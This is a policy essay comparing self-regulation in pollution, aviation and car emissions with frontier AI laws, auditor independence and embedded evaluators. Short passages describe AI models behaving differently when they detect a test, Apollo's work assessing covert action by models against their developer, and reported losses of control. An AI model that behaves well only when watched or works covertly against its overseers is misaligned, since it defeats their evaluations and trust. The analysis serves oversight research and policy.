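Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989, after a cluster of childhood leukemia cases in Woburn that many residents blamed on contamination. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), industry negotiated this planning law to avoid a ban on many toxic chemicals that an environmental group looked likely to win. A factory must trace how toxic chemicals move through its plant, write a plan for using less of them, and report on its planning to the state. A state-authorized planner must certify that the plan meets the law's criteria, but the factory doesn't have to follow the plan or meet any target.

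In that respect the law is weaker than SB 53, which makes a developer follow its framework. Even so, laws of this kind seem to have worked. Only some states had them, so *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes at plants under a planning law with changes at other plants, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. This comparison helps to separate the effect of the laws from a decline in pollution that was happening anyway. Total releases fell by an extra 30 percent or so at plants under the laws, and the extra fall lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law. These plants were also more likely to change their production so that it created less waste.

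*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a second study of these state programs, found a smaller fall of about 12 percent. The fall was 24 percent in states that adopted their programs early and 5 percent in states that adopted them late. Both studies rely on figures that the factories reported about themselves, so some of the improvement may reflect changes in how they reported. Pounds are also a poor measure of danger, since a factory can cut tons of a mild solvent and keep a small amount of a deadly chemical.

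Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, explain that requiring a plan can change what a firm does even if nobody has to follow the plan, because looking for savings costs money. Suppose a search for ways to use less solvent costs a factory $50,000 and has a one-in-three chance of finding a change that saves $120,000. The search would save $40,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so a manager who cares only about profit won't order it. If the law requires the search, the factory has to spend the $50,000 anyway, and the manager will adopt any saving it finds.

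This also suggests why the effect faded, since a factory can make each cheap change only once. Pressure from outside the factory probably also helped the laws succeed. Federal law made companies publish their toxic releases, and some managers were shocked to find their own companies near the top of the list of polluters. In Massachusetts, managers also knew that the alternative to planning might be a ban.

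Where companies had less to gain or fear, the results were worse. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) examined a voluntary federal program that offered no incentive of its own for cutting emissions, and found that the program seemed to have little to do with participants' reductions. Coglianese and Nash report that British plants that adopted formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers more, but had as many accidents and enforcement actions as similar plants without them. They still conclude that most of the evidence links these systems with better environmental performance. But the British result suggests that judging AI developers by their paperwork could be misleading.

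### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to make technical findings on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had just over 40 people. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

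The plane's large engines tended to push its nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

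Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a small addition to an existing system that would act only in rare, high-speed conditions. It later extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

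The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report of September 2020 described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

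Those employees owed a duty to the FAA but depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. A thorough account of MCAS could have made that training more likely.

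Boeing had a strong interest in avoiding a crash. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost the company about $20 billion. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) observes that an airline would lose its customers if its planes were prone to crashing. The MAX shows why this interest isn't enough. A schedule and a sales contract put pressure on people every day, while a crash seemed unlikely to the people making decisions.

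The FAA was supposed to resist that pressure, but it had other problems besides a staff shortage. The Inspector General had warned in 2015 that it lacked an effective way to focus its oversight of delegated work on the greatest risks. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers, including on protecting the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A regulator therefore needs managers who will act on warnings as well as staff who can understand them.

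Defenders of delegation can point to its longer record. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and large American airlines and their regional partners went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without an accident that killed more than one person. In December 2020, Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over it through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The agency must now approve each employee who acts for it. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical systems. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and may not interfere with the employees' work for the FAA or retaliate against employees who report safety violations.

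Boeing's problems continued after the new law. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not reinstalled its bolts. Congress had mainly tried to fix the approval of designs, but this was a manufacturing failure.

Regulators of North Sea oil and gas also let companies write their own safety plans, but they examine those plans much more closely. According to the National Academies, British and Norwegian officials review an operator's plans before work can begin. British inspectors then spend days at a facility, talking to workers and watching what they do. This takes a large staff relative to the number of facilities, which is under 500. The American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and most of the inspectors were used to checklists. When it began requiring management plans as well,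 it made operators hire independent auditors because it couldn't find or train enough of its own.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the United States, carmakers test their own cars' emissions and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests. In the laboratory, the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody steers it. Volkswagen's software detected these tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

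Researchers uncovered the problem by testing cars on the road. More inspectors would not have found it by repeating the official test, because the car would have detected the test and passed again. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads, hoping to show European regulators that diesels could meet strict limits. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed the official test in a California state laboratory.

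The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator retested them and found they still polluted too much. The state and the EPA then said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the fraud to them in September 2015, about seven years after the first of the cars went on sale in the United States. Around 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. The company agreed to a civil settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016, pleaded guilty to criminal charges the next year, and paid another $4.3 billion in American penalties. European regulators added road tests to their approval process for new models.

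The case was possible because anyone could obtain a car and measure its exhaust, the law set a numerical limit, and the agencies could keep the next year's models off the market. The National Academies recommend a more general version of the researchers' approach, monitoring measures that the official standard leaves out. A company that prepares for one test will find it harder to prepare for all the others.

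### How far the lessons apply to frontier AI

| | Toxic chemicals | Boeing 737 MAX | Volkswagen diesels | Frontier AI under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the plan or runs the tests | The factory | Boeing, partly on the FAA's behalf | The carmaker | The developer |
| What outsiders could measure | Releases, mainly from the factory's own reports | Very little before the crashes | Exhaust on the road | Released models, but not internal ones |
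| What the agency could refuse | Nothing under the planning law | The aircraft's certificate | Approval to sell new models | Nothing |
| How many companies | Thousands | One | Dozens of carmakers | A handful of large developers |

Planning should help most with AI dangers that also cost the developer money. A company doesn't want thieves to copy its model, and its customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions. If a framework makes the company look for these weaknesses, the company will have good reason to fix the ones it finds. Frontier developers can also afford to plan well, unlike the small gas utilities that told American pipeline regulators they lacked the engineers to do so.

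But the factories in Bennear's study gained from searches that many of them would not otherwise have made. The largest AI developers were already publishing frameworks before SB 53, so the law probably can't produce a similar gain. The factories also had some incentive to search, because what they found could save them money. A developer won't save much money by finding out that its model could help a stranger build a weapon, so the law has to supply the incentive.

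California is in a weaker position than the FAA was, because its Office of Emergency Services cannot make a developer answer questions. The FAA's overseers, about 40 people, could ask Boeing for documents and had in-house engineers to consult, yet the agency still misunderstood MCAS. The National Academies treat a regulator's ability to enforce as a precondition for management-based rules, and warn that the rules will work less well without it.

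MCAS also shows how a safety assessment can become outdated when a product changes. Boeing's engineers thought of MCAS as a modest change to a familiar system. OpenAI similarly defended testing intermediate versions of its models by saying they were nearly identical to the released ones, which may be true. A regulator can't evaluate such claims unless it hears about the changes in time.

The comparison with Volkswagen is weakest on measurement. Engineers on both sides accept the number from an instrument in the trunk of a car, but no equivalent instrument can measure how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation, so two competent testers may disagree about a model without either being dishonest. Outsiders can test a released model, but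 they usually can't remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them, and they have no access to models that the developer uses only internally.

AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, without being programmed to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes produced statements that it suspected a test. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their cars emitted on the road, but a developer whose model behaves well only during tests may sincerely believe its own safety report. In that case, an investigator searching the developer's messages would find no evidence of a lie.

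Some technical checks could help with this, but they need someone outside the company to vouch for them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models while people are using them. It rates industry self-regulation the weakest, largely because three of the checks it considers mean little without a trusted outside verifier. It does rate self-regulation above the alternatives in one area, keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor.

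Because there are so few developers, a regulator with a dozen good specialists could get to know every company in a way that the American offshore inspectors never could. But having so few developers, most of which follow the same laws, also leaves researchers with almost no comparison group. Bennear could detect the effect of the planning laws only because she had thousands of factories to compare.

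Rare disasters make this problem much worse. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year and a law cuts it to 1 percent. The chance of getting through ten years without one rises from about 82 to 90 percent. A quiet decade would be almost as likely without the law as with it, even though the law halves the annual risk. The National Academies accept that safety plans may reduce the risk of rare accidents even if no one can prove it. They suggest that regulators collect data on near misses and other events that may precede a disaster.

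AI developers already have such events. OpenAI disclosed more than 80 losses of control to California, which is enough for an investigator to look for patterns. If developers had to report near misses, the state would have data closer to what made the pollution studies possible, though the reports would still depend on what developers noticed and how they described it.

Aviation and car regulators could also limit the damage once they knew about it. Airlines parked their 737 MAXs within days of the second crash, and Volkswagen bought back or repaired hundreds of thousands of cars. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

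## Outside auditors and who pays them

A state that lacks the specialists to check a developer's work can require the developer to hire them. Illinois is the first state to do this for frontier AI. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must retain an independent auditor each year, and a company that qualifies after that date has 90 days to start. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors.

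### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois act does not require a state official to approve the developer's choice of auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know the technical side of frontier model safety. An accounting firm without such specialists on staff could qualify if it had used them as contractors.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment, or its size, depend on the findings. It therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, though it can still hire a different auditor the year after a bad one. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract or a gift of computing credits would count. It also doesn't stop an auditor's employee from joining the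 developer a week after signing the report.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can limit note-taking and copying, require confidentiality, and make the auditor read the materials on its premises. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the model, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate for it.

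The auditor examines compliance with only the section of the act that covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and misleading statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor would therefore check how a developer's framework handles incidents, but wouldn't have to decide whether the developer should have reported a particular incident to the state.

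In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which are the procedures that make sure staff do what the company has decided. An example is a rule against releasing a model until someone outside the product team has approved the test results. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used, and the kind of information they reviewed.

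Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If an auditor hired in January 2028 delivers the report that December, the public may not see it until January 2029.

The developer redacts the audit report itself, on much the same grounds as it redacts its framework. Officials can ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The act does exempt unredacted audit reports held by officials from the public records law, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or a court might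 order it to during a lawsuit. But officials need some suspicion before they sue, and the developer may have redacted the passages that would raise it.

A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that breaks its framework. The act contains no penalty for an auditor who does the work badly.

### Keeping promises and testing models

The audit should be most useful for breaches that outsiders can rarely see, such as cutting a promised test short. An auditor with the test records can discover this in an afternoon, and developers who know that will be less tempted to stop early. But a developer whose framework promised only four days of testing passes if it completes them, because the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether four days was enough.

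Testing whether a model is safe is a different job from auditing whether a company kept its promises. A tester tries to get dangerous help from the model, break its safeguards or catch it deceiving its users, and may find serious problems even if the company kept every promise. The two jobs overlap when a promise depends on a technical judgment, such as whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.

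An auditor would also have to interpret vague promises. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor paid by OpenAI would have had to choose between two defensible readings of the company's framework. The auditor would have had no deviation to report under OpenAI's reading, but would have recorded a material deviation, along with OpenAI's explanation, under the Midas Project's.

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that usually refers to the accounting profession's rules for checking financial statements. These rules cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent, but not how long to search for jailbreaks. They could still improve frameworks, because the profession requires accountants to use objective criteria when they check something other than financial statements. If a framework only promised to test "thoroughly", a strict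 auditor would have to report that nobody could check that promise, and the developer might then write a more precise one.

### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires AI developers to hire an auditor, and SB 813 expressly rules out such a requirement. Unless the legislature adopts Newsom's November proposals, the two laws regulate a service that developers can choose whether to buy.

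SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria, though Newsom has ordered it to finish the criteria sooner. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs enough experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. An organization may take payment at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result. Each year it must send the agency and the legislature a report on its methods and funding. The law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any particular model.

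A developer gains very little in court from using one of these organizations, though it would have gained much more under early versions of the bill. The first version to address this subject would have let a developer sued over an injury defeat the claim by showing that an approved body had certified its model. A later version would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. The enacted law provides only that an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can weigh the audit with the other evidence, and the victim could presumably point to any weakness that the auditor found and the developer ignored.

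The legislature was right to drop the stronger protections. If any approved body could shield a developer from liability, developers would look for the most lenient one.

The enacted law also lacks the state commission described in Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, which would have written voluntary safety standards. Earlier versions of the bill included one, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) shows. The definition of an audit changed too. In an earlier text, an auditor would have assessed whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security under state law. In the final text, an auditor assesses the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with the law. Designated organizations must still know how to judge a model's risks, but an audit under the statute no longer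 has to include such a judgment.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of this kind in California must first join a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the requirements. An auditor submits contact details, any certifications, the standards it uses and a description of itself of up to 500 words, but there is no examination. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

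The rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. A registered auditor can't take an audit if any business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, and it can't audit its own work for the client. It also can't assign anyone who worked at the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The auditor must disclose in its report what it couldn't examine. The report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

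Staff can move more easily in the other direction, from auditor to developer. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited. The enacted law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could start at the developer within days of signing the report.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This makes it easy for large accounting firms to enter the market. They have long experience checking internal controls, but they will have to hire or borrow people who understand AI models.

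### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more ambitious arrangement: embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. The companies and the evaluators first had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

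On 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can object in public without revealing what it had to remove.

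METR has better terms on confidentiality and redactions than an auditor will have under the Illinois act, which lets the developer impose confidentiality and gives the auditor no right to complain about redactions. But METR's terms come from a private agreement that Anthropic can end or rewrite, while a developer can't opt out of the Illinois act.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest of three tiers of access, which means it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it.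 A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard, however good Faculty's specialists are.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A six-person team from Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against the company, whether they have tried to, and whether OpenAI could detect their reasoning if they did. OpenAI will provide unreleased models, training data and monitoring records.

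Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

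The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI's September pledge, because the evaluators get the access each project needs rather than the access an employee has. That is a fair reading of the terms, but the assessments still cover some of the most important questions about an unreleased model, and OpenAI was not legally required to commission them.

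Employees may also hesitate to speak to the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, evaluators who rely on candid conversations will learn less.

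OpenAI says its agreements are a way to honor the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's clauses. The companies agreed to meet to set standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law later might make sense.

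The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. The accord also calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work "as intended", a standard the company sets for itself.

| Arrangement | Required by law? | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor examines | Where the findings go |
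|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Yes | The developer | Compliance with the framework and related duties | Redacted copy to the state and the public |
| California's verification organizations | No | The developer | The risks of an AI system, and any compliance work it orders | No duty to publish findings on a model |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | METR publishes them, with narrow redactions |
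| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No | OpenAI | Covert behavior by models and ways to detect it | Apollo publishes two reports, with redactions |
| White House accord | No | Each company | Whether the company's controls work as intended | A committee of the board |

### What happened when Gujarat changed who pays

In every row of the table, the developer chooses its auditor. Where the developer also pays, the auditor has a reason to please the company it is judging. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with polluting factories in western India.

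The state of Gujarat had for years required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

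Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Soon after the audit, independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

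Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while re-checks put the true figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution but had little reason under the old system to report it accurately.

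The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop relative to the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants improved most. Those plants had nothing to fear from the regulator as long as their auditors were hiding their pollution.

Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pooled fee or the re-checks. It is also a closer match for audits of whether a developer did what it promised than for audits of how dangerous a model is. A second auditor can read the same test logs to see whether a developer spent the promised four weeks on testing, just as a second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney. A re-check of how dangerous a model is would prove less, because a second specialist could honestly disagree with the first.

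Well-known firms in rich countries have failed in a similar way. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. If one agency was too strict, a bank could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that 83 percent of those securities were later downgraded. The agencies had also relied on poor statistical models and too little data on falling house prices, so the fees don't fully explain the failure. But an agency that earns its money from ratings has less reason to look for faults in its models.

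A frontier AI auditor would have even fewer customers than the rating agencies had. If it has three clients and one leaves after a critical report, it loses a third of its income.

### Who could do the work

The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements involve just six outside organizations: METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Faculty. METR works at both companies. A few others, such as Irregular and Redwood Research, have done similar work, and government institutes in Britain and the United States can test models too.

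Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, a total of 24 person-months. An assessment of that size at each of six large developers would need just 12 specialists working full time for a year. But Apollo is studying only a few claims about covert behavior. A developer's framework also covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, the security of model weights and internal management, and few people understand more than one or two of these subjects.

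Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks even METR's team at Anthropic is far too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has some interest in a bigger market for them, but the numbers support him. Six people can investigate a few important questions well, but they can't vouch for everything a company with thousands of employees does in a year.

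Many of these organizations also have ties to the developers.

- METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, announced in April 2025 that Anthropic had invested in it. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the Illinois rule would bar it from hiring Goodfire as its auditor. OpenAI could hire Goodfire, even though the firm would then be auditing a competitor of one of its own investors.
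- Accenture sells services together with Anthropic. Illinois would have to decide whether a joint business counts as a financial interest. California's broader rule on business relationships would be harder for it to satisfy.

None of this shows that anyone has softened a report. The field is so small that most of its experts have worked at a leading developer or know people who do, and an auditor without such ties might not know where to look. Payments to auditors are easier to regulate than their personal ties. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was, as always, who would pay, and that evaluators needed a workable business model.

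Auditors funded by donations don't need fees from developers, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds. But a few philanthropists provide a large part of the money for AI safety research, and donors can change their minds, so audits that the law requires every year can't depend on donations.

Auditors also need standards to audit against, and the existing ones cover company management better than they cover the models themselves. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organization should manage AI, and companies can pay an accredited body to certify that they follow it. Anthropic obtained this certification in January 2025. Certification shows that a company has assigned responsibilities and regularly reviews its risks, but not whether a terrorist could persuade its latest model to help.

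METR has proposed basic conditions for evaluations, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. A statute could easily include these. Standards for the tests themselves will take longer, and developers will help write them. The companies that signed the White House accord intend to set standards together, and SB 813 requires California's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is necessary, but their employers would benefit from standards that are easy to pass.

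### Making auditors more independent

The simplest change would be for a state official to assign the auditor for each developer's yearly audit, either at random or from a short list of qualified bodies. The auditor would then have no reason to please the developer, because the developer couldn't replace it over a harsh report. Bank supervision already works in a similar way, since a bank can neither choose nor dismiss its examiners. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic itself compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison isn't perfect.

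Assigning auditors requires the state to know who is qualified, and it also provokes resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced the system. Under the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft described by DLA Piper, the government would license and oversee verification organizations, but developers would hire them. That would exclude the worst auditors, but a developer could still pick the most lenient of the rest.

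With a pooled fee, developers would no longer pay their auditors directly. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, and could collect audit fees the same way. If a thorough audit costs $5 million, the largest developers could easily afford it. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, it would be about 1 percent of revenue, so the objection that audits are expensive has some force for the smallest companies covered. A pool could address this by charging according to revenue.

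Re-checks make a false report risky for the auditor, but they work less well when there are few clients. Suppose an auditor has k clients that pay equal fees. If it writes an honest, critical report, it loses one of them. If it writes a false, clean report, it keeps that client, but a re-check exposes it with probability q, and the state then takes away its registration and with it all k clients. Honesty pays only if

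q × k > 1

An auditor with 20 clients stays honest if the state exposes more than one in 20 false reports, but an auditor with two clients must expect exposure more than half the time. The formula leaves out conscience, reputation and lawsuits, all of which favor honesty. It also implies that re-checks and state assignment work well together, because an auditor who no longer loses a client over an honest report needs only an occasional re-check to stay honest.

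Rotation makes auditors care less about keeping a client they will lose anyway, and it lets a new team question what the previous one accepted. American accounting firms must change the partner in charge of a public company's audit every five years, and the European Union generally requires large companies to change audit firms after ten. Frequent rotation would be a mistake in frontier AI for now, because a new team may need months to learn how a company's systems work and there are few other teams to rotate to.

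Liability would let the state or an injured person sue an auditor who signed a false report. In 2015 the rating agency Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states over its mortgage ratings. Large accounting firms can insure against such claims, but one of that size would bankrupt a nonprofit like METR. If auditors were liable for every honest mistake, the best evaluators might leave the work to firms with bigger legal departments. The law could avoid most of this problem by making auditors liable only for reports they knew were false or signed without caring whether they were true.

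Of these changes, state assignment of auditors combined with a pooled fee and re-checks has the best evidence, since a similar combination worked in Gujarat. States could start with compliance audits, where a second auditor can check the facts.

Developers object that every outsider with access is another person who might leak a secret or have a laptop stolen. The danger is real, because a copy of a leading model's weights would be worth billions. But a compliance auditor seldom needs the weights, and can read sensitive documents on the company's premises, as Illinois allows. Reuters reports that developers have discussed having company employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. These precautions would reduce independence more than they improve security. Staff will speak less freely with another company employee in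 the room, and a ban on working for two laboratories would shrink an already small supply of evaluators if it applied to whole organizations. Anthropic's agreement with METR takes a better approach, keeping the work of METR's embedded team secret even from other METR researchers.

Critics who want stronger regulation worry instead that a clean audit will reassure people more than it should. An Illinois auditor may find that a developer has "substantially complied" with a weak framework, and the company can then advertise itself as "independently audited for safety". The ban on misleading statements might apply to this claim, though the company would reply that an independent auditor had checked its safety framework. Illinois could partly address the problem by copying California's rule that auditors must disclose what they couldn't examine. It could also require the published summary to state,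 in its first lines, whether the auditor tested the model or only read the developer's records.
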